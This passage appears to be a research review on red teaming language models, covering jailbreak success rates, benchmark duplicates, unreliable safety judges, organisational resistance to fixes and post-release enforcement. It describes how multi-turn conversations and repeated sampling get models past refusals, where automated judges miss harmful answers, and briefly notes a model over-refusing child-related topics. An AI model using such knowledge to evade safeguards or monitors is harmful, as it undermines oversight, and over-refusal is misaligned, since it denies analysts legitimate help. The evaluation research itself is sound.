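Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to an older Llama model. They generated 50 answers to each at a high temperature, which makes answers more random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that earlier researchers had reported for the best jailbreak on that model, though the judges weren't identical. A rate based on many tries is still useful if the team is worried about a persistent attacker, but the rate for a single try is more relevant for an ordinary user who asks once.

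Near-duplicate prompts can also distort the rate. Suppose a team sends the summary feature 100 clearly different violent messages, and ten produce gory summaries, including one formatted as a film script. The team then adds 25 copies of one message, changing only the names, and every copy gets the same result as the original. The rate of gory summaries rises from 10% to 28% if the team copied the film script, and falls to 8% if it copied a message whose summary wasn't gory.

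| Test set | Messages | Gory summaries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 different messages | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| The same, plus 25 copies of the film script | 125 | 35 | 28% |
| The same, plus 25 copies of a message that failed | 125 | 10 | 8% |

The feature is equally safe in every row. If the team counts each group of near-duplicates once, the rate goes back to 10%. The copies still show that the film-script fault doesn't depend on the characters' names.

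Well-known test sets contain many such copies. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to at least one other. Under a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% of its prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of maths problems. Under the same looser definition, 16% of HarmBench's prompts were duplicates. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that may benefit from doubts about free test sets. The result also depends on how one measures similarity. Larsen compared the prompts as strings of characters and kept 491 of AdvBench's 520. But two interviewees independently complained of repetition in the sets they had reused.

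Coverage is how many of the relevant harms or situations a test reaches, and diversity is how much its prompts differ from one another. A hundred differently worded requests for bomb instructions would be diverse but cover only one harm. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) calculates diversity as 1 minus Self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences the prompts share. An automated attacker could raise its diversity score by rewording its prompts without finding a new kind of failure.

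*SORRY-Bench* (2024) reports that ten earlier test sets had too many prompts about topics such as fraud and sexual content, and too few about self-harm. It introduces a balanced set with ten prompts for each of 44 categories. A balanced set makes neglected harms easier to see, but its overall failure rate doesn't reflect how often users encounter each harm, so the rates for individual categories are more useful.

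A team also needs to know whether it can repeat a failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures repeatability by trying to trigger each failure again in independent trials. The less often a failure recurs, the more times an engineer has to rerun the test to check a repair.

### Answers that are hard to count

Some answers begin with a refusal and then comply. A summary might open by refusing to describe violence and then describe a wound. It makes sense to count this as a failure, because the recipient has still read the description. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Level 3 included answers that gave some relevant information but with warnings or gaps.

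Other answers sound harmful but are useless. One interviewee said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may answer a question about bombs with made-up instructions. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then supplied a sauce recipe. They distinguish between doing what the user asked and giving an answer that could hurt someone.

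Wan and colleagues' rule depended on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, steps towards the goal counted as a success for the attacker even if they wouldn't fully work. Fake news had to be plausible enough to cause harm, so an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear wouldn't count. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked only at whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work. That approach suits a team checking whether refusal training has failed, but a team estimating the danger to the public would want to know whether the instructions work.

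Results also change between runs. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random choices). A judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels in different runs. Even at the lowest temperature, labels changed for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because the judge was inconsistent. For one model, a single test matched the overall result for a request 92.5% of the time.

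Labels varied most for answers to copyright requests. For 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same label, which was not true of any self-harm request. Larsen suggests that the models were uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text was harmful. Two of the researchers interviewed, including the one who removed the copyright prompts, also found it hard to say whether giving a user the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song should count as a violation.

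Differences in law cause similar trouble. One interviewee working abroad struggled to label prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home. A model can also fail differently in different languages. When another interviewee asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would harm their eyesight, the English answer was that it would inevitably ruin their vision, and that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese answer was not to worry and to use the phone freely. A team that tested only in English would miss the careless reassurance in the Chinese answer.

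Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested only single turns, meaning one prompt and one answer. Another, who studied longer conversations, found that a model might refuse a direct request for bomb instructions but give them after several messages that hid the purpose. Single turns take less work to run and label, but they can't show this kind of failure or a chatbot gradually becoming manipulative.

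None of the 22 reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, though some had done so in other research. One acknowledged that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. OpenAI's work with clinicians and Microsoft's work with psychologists suggest that companies can be better placed to involve such experts.

### Keywords, classifiers, LLM judges and people

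The simplest automatic check searches the answer for certain words. Some researchers look for harmful words, and others look for phrases that signal a refusal. Wan and colleagues tested a common list of 37 refusal phrases, which includes "I'm sorry" and "never". An attack counts as successful if the answer contains none of them. This check takes very little compute, but it would classify an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal, and a harmless joke as a successful attack.

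A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, such as safe and unsafe. An LLM judge can follow written instructions, so a team can tell it what to count as a failure. The two overlap, because tools like Llama Guard are language models trained specifically to classify text. Human reviewers can use context and specialist knowledge, but they are slow and expensive. Eight of the 22 interviewees used some human review, and most interviewees had no particular criteria for choosing reviewers.

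Wan and colleagues compared eight automatic checkers on 1,040 answers to AdvBench requests from two older Llama models. The first author labelled every answer and found 48 successful attacks. The table shows six of the checkers, with precision and recall calculated from the published counts. The LLM judges used GPT-4o.

| Checker | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
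|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 60% | 85% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 69% | 94% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 82% | 56% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 22% | 27% | 0.21 |
| LLM judge, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 67% | 67% | 0.65 |
| LLM judge, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 83% | 81% | 0.81 |

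Human labels show little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the HarmBench classifier makes Llama 3 look safer and OpenAI's tool makes it look more dangerous. OpenAI's tool received only the answers, not the requests, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews.

A success rate can also be correct when individual decisions are wrong. The judge that used a scale without criteria flagged 48 answers, as many as the human did, but 16 were false alarms and it missed 16 real successes. An engineer who used its list would waste time on a third of the flagged answers. The rate also depended on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score gave 1.3%.

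All these figures depend on one person's labels. Wan and colleagues note that a reviewer who can program can check code but may accept an invented fact about an unfamiliar country. A company team that judges answers against its own behaviour policy has a better starting point, but somebody still has to decide the cases that the policy leaves unclear.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. It tested four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, against human labels for answers from four open models under attack. When harmful and harmless answers were equally common, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

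Much of the difference probably comes from how the answers were chosen. The audit's labellers saw only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed that 918 of the 1,040 answers were not successful attacks, so a judge could do well overall and still do badly on the doubtful cases.

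The audit still gives reason to doubt the success rates reported for attacks that make many attempts and stop at the first flag. Only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers, or 22%, were harmful according to the human labels. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate came last after a correction for false flags. The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, so it leaves out any real successes the judge missed. A team can reduce the risk of mistaking a false flag for a success by collecting several flagged answers to a request before deciding that the attack works.

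Adding more judges doesn't reliably help. One interviewee used three automatic evaluators, hoping they would make up for each other's weaknesses. In the audit, judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong, which suggests they share blind spots.

*SIRAJ* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, with an LLM judge agreeing with human labels on 94 of 100 randomly chosen tests of AI agents. But that figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, which can be high. In Wan and colleagues' data, OpenAI's tool agreed with the human on 92% of answers, while a checker that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%.

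A judge's mistakes can also make one model look safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The error rates below follow from their figures.

- On system A, the judge catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe answers. The measured rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%.
- On system B, it catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe answers. The measured rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60%.

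System B looks much worse, though the two are equally safe. To avoid this, a team needs to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model it compares, and again when it tries a new kind of attack.

None of these studies used a leading 2026 model as the judge. A newer model would probably make fewer plain errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb. The team would still have to tell it whether an obvious joke counts as fake news.

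### Why human reviewers disagree

Suppose two reviewers disagree about whether a summary is safe. One of them may have mistakenly rated the incoming message instead of the summary, in which case the team should correct the instructions. The policy may be unclear, in which case the policy writer needs to revise it. Or both reviewers may understand the policy but disagree about what is harmful, which clearer wording won't resolve. Many teams take a majority vote, which hides the reason for the disagreement.

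Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, developed a method at Apple for finding the reason without asking annotators to explain themselves. People often can't describe accurately how they made a decision, and written explanations take time. An Annotator Policy Model instead infers a person's working rules from the labels they have already given:

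1. A language model lists concepts that may matter for safety, such as "ammunition". The main list had 483.
2. Software records which concepts appear in each text, without deciding whether they are harmful there.
3. A simple model learns which concepts, or combinations of them, predict that the annotator will label a text unsafe. It assumes a text is safe unless something counts against it.
4. Researchers compare two annotators' models and look for rules that appear in only one.

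To test the method, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to label texts as if weapons were safe, and then as if drugs were safe. The resulting models showed the difference correctly. Models of five LLM annotators and of two datasets' original labels predicted between 71% and 91% of the labels correctly. But one rule-based model caught only 47% of the texts its annotator had called unsafe, so an annotator may use rules that its model lacks.

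The researchers then applied the method to 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for the safety of the chatbot's replies. They compared each person's rules with rules learned from safety experts' labels. Some people had called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot replied safely. These people had apparently misunderstood what to rate.

Other people objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues treat these as cases of unclear policy, because the instructions didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough.

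The researchers built models for groups of annotators to look for differences in values. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators tended to label this unsafe, perhaps because they saw it as medical advice, while those with a high school education or less tended to label it safe. The researchers don't claim that education caused the difference, and they warn against using a group's rules to predict what any one person thinks.

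People still have to interpret the patterns the method finds. Someone who objects when a chatbot changes the subject may have understood the instructions but believe that it should challenge racism. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear policy and differing values often overlap, and that their models show what people disagree about but not why. A team could clarify the instructions and ask the same people to rate the conversations again. Any remaining disagreement would be more likely to reflect their values. Oesterling and colleagues leave that kind of test to future work.

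They also suggest adding rules from under-represented groups to those learned from the majority, so that the policy covers harms the majority overlooked. Because the models learn only reasons to call something unsafe, the added rules can only make the policy stricter. A group that thinks the majority is too cautious, such as the Apple specialists who wanted to allow sexual messages between consenting partners, would have no influence on the result.

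## Getting findings fixed before release

Once a team agrees that an answer counts as a failure, someone has to decide whether to fix the product before launch, launch it anyway or wait. The red teamer usually reports to a product team or a client and rarely makes that decision. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends tracking each finding, ranking it by risk, fixing it, and checking that the fix hasn't caused a new problem.

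Teams need a measure of severity to rank findings. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated platform that records each failure with the prompt, the reply, the attack method and a link to the whole conversation. The platform rates severity on a five-step scale from "info" to "critical", based on how fully the model complied with the attacker's goal and what kind of goal it was. This method is quick and consistent, but it doesn't measure how many users would run into the failure. It also works poorly for failures that involve no attacker, such as a summary that makes a former partner's threat sound mild, where the model may have followed its policy perfectly.

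The team also has to decide what counts as fixed. With ordinary software, an engineer can often patch a flaw and close the report. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that some AI flaws can't be patched, and that testers should record the general weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. For example, a filter against hidden instructions might stop one scam email but miss the next.

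A clean retest is weaker evidence than it looks. If the repaired summary feature still failed 6% of the time, it would have about a one in 20 chance of producing no gory summaries in 50 attempts. With a million violent messages a month, it would produce 60,000 gory summaries. The team needs to choose an acceptable failure rate before the retest, because afterwards it will be strongly tempted to accept whatever rate it measured.

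### Who can delay a launch

Product managers set a product's priorities and coordinate the people who build it. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) found that the product managers they interviewed tended to see themselves as guardrails, who upheld standards set by senior management and left ethical decisions to people above them or to specialist teams. Engineers and designers often assume that the product manager decides, and earlier research described product managers as gatekeepers. The study included interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product roles, most of them in the US, the UK and Canada.

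Launches involved so many teams and so much bureaucracy, one manager said, that "I'm just trusting my colleagues" to have approved the product. If the engineers leave the decision to the product manager, who leaves it to a specialist team that can only advise, a serious finding can pass through three departments without anyone deciding what to do about it. The managers also had a personal reason not to intervene, because promotions and rewards were, as one put it, "very tied to shipping stuff".

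According to Smith and colleagues, a manager can keep private data out of a chatbot without asking anyone, but needs money, staff or senior support to run an audit, red team a product or delay its launch.

In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge. Only 14.2% had done adversarial testing or red teaming, the least common of the eight practices listed. This figure doesn't measure how many AI products are tested, because the survey was open to people who only used chatbots in their work, about half the respondents were product managers, and another team may do the testing. The list didn't include delaying a launch, so the survey can't show how often that happens.

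Red teaming was much more common among respondents whose employers had a policy on responsible use of generative AI. Smith and colleagues describe some practices as up to 14 times more likely under the right conditions, but that figure is an odds ratio of 14.44. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of respondents without such a policy did red teaming, their odds would be 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or a 43% chance, which is about nine times as high as 5%. The survey also can't show that the policies caused the testing, since a company that takes risk seriously may well adopt both.

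### When testing comes last

In 11 of the accounts that Ren and colleagues collected, red teaming began after developers had built the software, and in four it began just before public release. Acting on a finding that late can mean rebuilding a product rather than changing a plan. Ren and colleagues call pushback against such findings organisational resistance. One contractor said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win because it would save "a lot of potential trouble later on".

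Another contractor's team tested weather-prediction software. The testers got it to produce false disaster reports and added entertaining details. Managers liked the results and considered using them to promote the product on social media. But the testers also found a way into the back end and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. The defenders couldn't fix the flaw because it was in the system's architecture. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks, and several leaders hinted that the team's approach was unsustainable.

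The managers seem to have reacted more to the cost of the repair than to the danger, since false disaster reports could hurt people too. But this is one tester's account. If the sensors were in live use, the managers had a good reason to stop anyone from switching them off.

Red teamers are often in a weak position to argue for fixes. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and at a research institute the whole red team was four part-time interns. An intern who reports an architectural flaw is telling senior colleagues to redo months of work.

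Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes take less work and the testers look less like troublemakers. With the weather system, someone could have questioned the access to the sensors at the design stage. Early red teaming would help less with faults that appear only in the finished model. To fix those, a company has to schedule time for repairs before it knows whether it will need any.

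### Aiming for second worst

Some companies fix what testers find, but only enough to avoid trouble with a regulator. Ren and colleagues call this "organizational mediocracy". One example is a test that checked a government chatbot against four or five thousand sensitive terms but could miss terrible advice that used none of them.

Experiments support the concern about lists. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that the area of risk named in the testers' instructions affected what they found about as much as the choice of model did. Testers may report few harms in an area because nobody told them to look there. A launch committee can't tell from the results alone whether this happened, so it should see the instructions too.

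An engineer at an e-commerce company explained why it aimed for minimal compliance. She said violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it put shareholders first. It would aim to be "the second least" compliant company in AI safety. She thought the safest company would give its customers a worse experience.

This strategy works only as long as another company does worse. If several companies adopt it, each can lower its standards as the others do, and a regulator who punishes only the worst offender will have little effect on the rest. One engineer's remark shows how a company could run all the required tests and still leave known faults in its product, though we can't tell from it how common the attitude is.

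One product manager in the study, who worked on AI for schools, disagreed. He wanted red teamers to look for misleading content as well as plainly harmful content. His team called misleading material "not good". For example, a child may believe a wrong explanation of fractions for years, even though it breaks no law and contains no banned word.

### Testers who know the defences

A third obstacle, which Ren and colleagues call organisational inertia, affects what decision-makers hear. Testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to attack it where the developers expect, and one manager told his testers to avoid strategies already documented online. In both cases the team may find very little, and its short report will look like good news to decision-makers.

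Suppose the developers of the summary feature have trained it on violent film scripts and jokes. A tester who sat in on their meetings tries the same kinds of text for two days and finds no faults. People at the launch meeting hear that two days of attacks failed. An outsider might have started with a badly transcribed voice message and found a fault in ten minutes.

One researcher described this as getting into the developers' "defense trap". Ren and colleagues compare it to a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to draw attackers away from the real target, though a defense trap can arise without anyone intending it. They suggest bringing in people from outside the organisation and using risk taxonomies to look for blind spots. Testers would also help a launch committee decide how much weight to give a lack of findings if they reported what they knew beforehand and which attacks they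 left out.

### Scores that don't point to a repair

Even a team willing to fix a problem may not know what to change. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products based on language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). The products included a legal research tool, a voice assistant for cars and a system that turns clinical conversations into notes. Seventeen interviewees described having evaluation data but struggling to turn it into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap.

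These were product teams, not safety staff at model developers. They mostly used other companies' models, which they couldn't retrain, and they tested whether a product was useful and accurate as well as safe. A model developer can also try to fix a problem by retraining the model, but it then has training as another possible cause to investigate.

One participant's team measured groundedness, meaning whether the documents a chatbot retrieves support its answer. The team chose this measure partly because it was the one colleagues "were rejecting the least". When the participant asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer was that they would monitor for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would make them withdraw the product.

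Comments from users can be just as hard to act on. Another team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronizing. The team accepted this, although the chatbot hadn't seemed patronizing to them. But they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies.

Causes are hard to separate. Suppose a chatbot answers employees' questions from company documents. A retrieval step searches for relevant passages, and the model writes an answer using those passages and a prompt with standing instructions. An employee asks how long parental leave is, and the chatbot says 12 weeks, although the company raised it to 16 last year.

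The search may have found only an old leaflet. The prompt may limit answers to one sentence, so the model left out the recent change. Or the model may have received the right passage and misread it. A groundedness score won't distinguish between these causes, and it could be perfect if the search found only the old leaflet, because that leaflet fully supports the wrong answer.

The team can read the passages that the search returned, then supply the right ones by hand and see whether the answer improves. It can also try a new prompt with each set of passages. The results for 100 questions might look like this:

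| Passages | Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | Original | 60 |
| Found by the search | Reworded | 62 |
| Supplied by hand | Original | 80 |
| Supplied by hand | Reworded | 94 |

The search causes much of the problem, since supplying the right passages corrects 20 answers even with the original prompt. The new prompt corrects only two answers when the search is poor, but 14 once the passages are right. The team could then try a different model on the remaining six questions. A real product has more parts, and one participant described a fault that came from "the combination of these six things" and took a separate set of tests to track down.

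### What teams did about it

Van der Maden and colleagues draw three pieces of advice from earlier research and from teams that coped better. The first is to plan the evaluation while designing the product. One participant listed the outcomes the team wanted to avoid, worked out what could lead to them, and turned the results into requirements. Every test checked a particular requirement, so a failed test showed which one the product hadn't met. Another participant recommended building the test tools before the features.

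The second is to keep notes on why outputs fail and what each fix did. Domain experts can help by explaining what is wrong with an answer as well as marking it wrong. One team said these notes had saved it weeks.

The third is to change one thing at a time, record the effect, and then keep or undo the change. This is better than starting from scratch, which one participant's team often did when it couldn't find the cause. But in the table's example, a team that began with the prompt would have gained two correct answers and might have undone a change that later proved valuable, so rejected changes are worth retesting after a major repair.

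Nobody has compared teams that follow this advice with teams that don't, and the participants were describing their own work. Teams also need time to act on the advice. When findings came late, one participant said, the response was "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later". The known faults then stayed in the product because nobody would pay to fix them. The red teamers in China described something similar, though they were a different kind of team in a separate study.

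### Filling in the form afterwards

An impact assessment should bring problems up earlier by having the people building a system write down whom it could harm, how, and what they will do about it. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied how people respond to these assessments at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible-AI procedures. Between April and November 2023, they observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions, 15 in all, and interviewed five employees.

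The organisation had templates, training and a governance team that coached people through the process, but data scientists largely ignored the templates. One developer said she would use them only if she had to, and another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had taught people to think of AI harm as bias about race or gender, so a project that involved neither seemed safe.

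The researchers then tested whether stories would make people take an assessment more seriously. They recruited practitioners who weren't especially interested in responsible AI and analysed sessions with 29 of them. Each person looked for harms in their own project, using two sections of Microsoft's assessment guide. They did the first section without help, and for the second, a language model supplied two stories about harm their system might cause. Some people got ordinary stories, and others got ones designed to be surprising, concrete and severe. One of the severe stories described a maintenance system that kept postponing repairs to a lift for disabled people because so few people used it.

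| Type of story | Minutes, first section | Minutes, second section | Harms, first section | Harms, second section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Surprising and severe | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.31 | 2.31 |

The figures are averages per person. Both kinds of story were about the same length, so reading time doesn't explain the difference. But people may have copied some of the extra harms from the stories. The software also selected the most severe stories, which could lead a team to prepare for dramatic accidents and neglect common annoyances. And finding one more harm in a research session doesn't mean the product will change.

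*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) describes 107 assessments carried out with people who build recommendation, personalization and subscription systems at an audio-streaming company, and interviews with eight stakeholders. A count of completed assessments doesn't show how many led to a fix. A review cited in *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025), a proposal to study practitioners' assumptions about harm, found that evaluations of responsible-AI tools usually test whether the tools are easy to use rather than whether they achieve their purpose.

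### When testing does change a product

Some findings do lead to repairs, as with the outdated video component at Microsoft and the therapy chatbot's long questionnaires.

An outside requirement can give testers more influence. The engineer who tested the virtual try-on app said early results fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store. The product director couldn't get the app into the store by asking the testers to be lenient. The shortfall put the team under a lot of pressure, and people joked that the director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

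A company can also restrict a release instead of delaying it. In 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and released Fable 5.1 to the public. A count of delayed launches would miss a decision like this.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. But several studies from 2024 and 2025 described leading companies that have set up oversight boards or that check AI tools against risk thresholds before deployment, though a threshold only has an effect if the company holds back a product that fails to meet it.

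Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. Interviewees may remember findings that caused arguments better than those that engineers fixed quickly. Companies have the opposite bias, because they would rather publicize a fault they fixed than one they knowingly shipped. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so there is little to compare the Chinese red teamers with.

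To find out which pattern is typical, researchers would need records of every serious finding for a set of releases chosen in advance, including cancelled products. The records would have to show when testers reported each problem, how severe they thought it was, who made the decision, and whether the problem was still there at launch. Counting delays wouldn't be enough, because a company that never delays a launch may be ignoring its testers or may have fixed everything in time. The share of severe findings still open on launch day would distinguish these two cases, if nobody had lowered the severity ratings to meet the deadline.

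## Enforcing policy after release

Once a product is public, trust-and-safety staff deal with its remaining faults and with customers who break the usage policy. Suppose a customer uses the product's summary feature on stolen messages. Software flags a request, a person reviews it, and an investigator looks at the rest of the account. The company may then warn or ban the customer, who can appeal. Staff use what they learned to improve the rules.

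There are no independent studies of the people who do this work at AI companies. Kelley and colleagues say that little research engages directly with trust-and-safety experts of any kind, and most of what exists concerns social media platforms. That leaves the AI companies' own accounts, which describe their software in more detail than the people who use it.

### From a flag to a ban

Software screens the traffic first, because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run alongside a conversation, each designed to detect one kind of harm. These classifiers are Claude models that Anthropic has instructed or specially trained for the task. Another program compares uploaded images with the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child sexual abuse material. People choose which harms the software looks for and how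 readily it flags them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions that cases also come from user reports.

OpenAI checks content on subjects such as biology and self-harm in two stages. A small, fast classifier picks out anything that might be relevant, then a slower model called Safety Reasoner checks it against a detailed taxonomy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI often starts with strict rules and adjusts them as staff learn more about the risks.

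Software can also act before a person reviews anything. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the answer altogether.

A reviewer then has to decide whether a flagged conversation breaks the usage policy. The customer may have mentioned that the messages came from a former partner's phone, but a lawyer whose client had handed over a phone as evidence might write much the same thing. Anthropic says it combines automated systems with human review, but it doesn't explain how reviewers settle such cases or how many flags a person reads.

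Some misuse only shows up across many requests. Anthropic's software for summarizing individual interactions also analyses the summaries for each account, so staff might discover that a customer has summarized messages from 30 different phones. Investigators compare an account's activity with normal patterns, check it against outside data and monitor hacker forums. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says they identify who is behind the activity when the evidence allows. Investigators may also do some red teaming. RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*, a biography of the team's head, says the team looks for new ways to evade Anthropic's safeguards.

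The company can warn the customer, suspend the account or close it. It may also report the case to the authorities. Anthropic says it shares findings with governments "when relevant", which leaves staff to judge whether stolen messages qualify. The process for reporting child sexual abuse material is more established. In the United States, platforms report it to a national clearinghouse, which received over 20 million reports in 2024, according to Kelley and colleagues.

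Staff also have to decide how much to tell the customer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to tell people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Saying nothing makes it harder for an attacker to find the limits, but it also leaves a legitimate user with a worse answer and unaware that there is anything to complain about.

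### What appeals can show

A banned customer can log in to Claude's website and fill in an appeal form. Anthropic says its Safeguards team, which also enforces the policy, can then investigate further. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals for the second half of 2024. About 4% of appeals succeeded, and Anthropic reversed roughly one ban in 700.

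Some of the other 699 bans may still have been wrong. Spammers with hundreds of accounts have little reason to appeal, but so does someone who wrongly lost a free account and can use another company's chatbot. To estimate the share of wrongful bans, Anthropic would need reviewers to check a random sample of bans, including those that were never appealed.

The number of bans is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) says it fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gave 1.45 million for the second half, and a July update gave 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. That large a rise could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups. The 2026 pages also list more grounds for enforcement than the 2025 ones, such as using Claude from an unsupported region, so an account can be banned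 without having produced anything harmful.

Staff can learn more from the details of individual cases than from these totals. Anthropic says it uses investigations to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. If reviewers keep disagreeing about cases involving lawyers with clients' phones, the policy writer needs to know. Staff can also look for failures that no rule covers, as Sheahan did by searching for conversations that upset users.

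### What the experts expected from generative AI

Kelley and colleagues asked experts how generative AI would change this kind of work. Between March 2024 and January 2025, they held five workshops in Asia, Europe and North America, each with eight to ten people who specialized in one subject: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism. The participants wrote cards about memorable experiences with generative AI and changes they expected within two years. They discussed how attackers might use the technology, and most groups also wrote optimistic stories about using it to reduce harm. Four researchers then looked for common themes in the transcripts, cards and stories.

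All five groups expected attackers to work faster and on a larger scale. A romance scammer who once wrote to a few people by hand can now supervise chatbots that write to many more. People with little technical skill can make fake nude images, and propagandists can write in languages they don't speak. One child-safety expert said the workload sometimes grew by "a couple of hundred percent" a year while resources stagnated.

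The experts expected the balance between attackers and defenders to shift differently in each field. Child-safety teams rely on hashes because the same few hundred thousand images used to recirculate, but a newly generated image matches no known hash. Scam investigators already faced automated attacks and thought both sides would gain. Election experts felt that attackers had the advantage long before generative AI. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise against giving every team the same tools and procedures.

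Participants wanted models to moderate the obvious cases and leave the ambiguous ones to people, which would also reduce reviewers' exposure to harmful material. Models might cover languages for which a company has no moderators. Kelley and colleagues add that models could write artificial examples for training classifiers.

Two of the hate and harassment experts saw problems with handing the easy cases to a model. One feared that managers would compare a cheap model that removed blatant hate speech with expensive people who puzzled over coded remarks, and would fire the people. The other said that easy cases help train moderators and reinforce a team's shared standards.

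In investigations, a model could group photographs of the same child, pick out the reports most likely to help police rescue someone, or trace the accounts and payment systems behind a scam. Kelley and colleagues say a significant barrier is that analysts know the harms, but most don't specialize in writing prompts, training models or designing agents. An investigator may recognize a scam from three messages but not know how to build an agent that follows the money through 50 accounts. An engineer could build it for them, but might not notice if it followed the wrong payments.

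Safety restrictions can also hinder trust-and-safety work. A model that avoids every topic involving children can't help a child-safety analyst, who may turn to a less secure open-weight model instead.

The workshops give good reasons to take these problems seriously, but the hopes expressed in them are weaker evidence, because the researchers asked for optimistic stories, four of the five researchers worked at Google, and the sessions took place in Google's offices. Kelley and colleagues didn't measure how many analysts lack technical skills. The discussions ended in January 2025, before agents became a routine part of the job.

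### When a model reads the policy

Classifiers that read a written policy take less technical skill to adjust, because an analyst can change what they flag by editing ordinary text. A traditional classifier learns the rule only from thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained for each new rule.

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, both called gpt-oss-safeguard, that take a policy and a piece of text and return a verdict with their reasoning. One tool, described in Mozilla.ai's guide *gpt-oss-safeguard*, gives the model the policy as its standing instructions and requires the reply to end with either "violation" or "safe".

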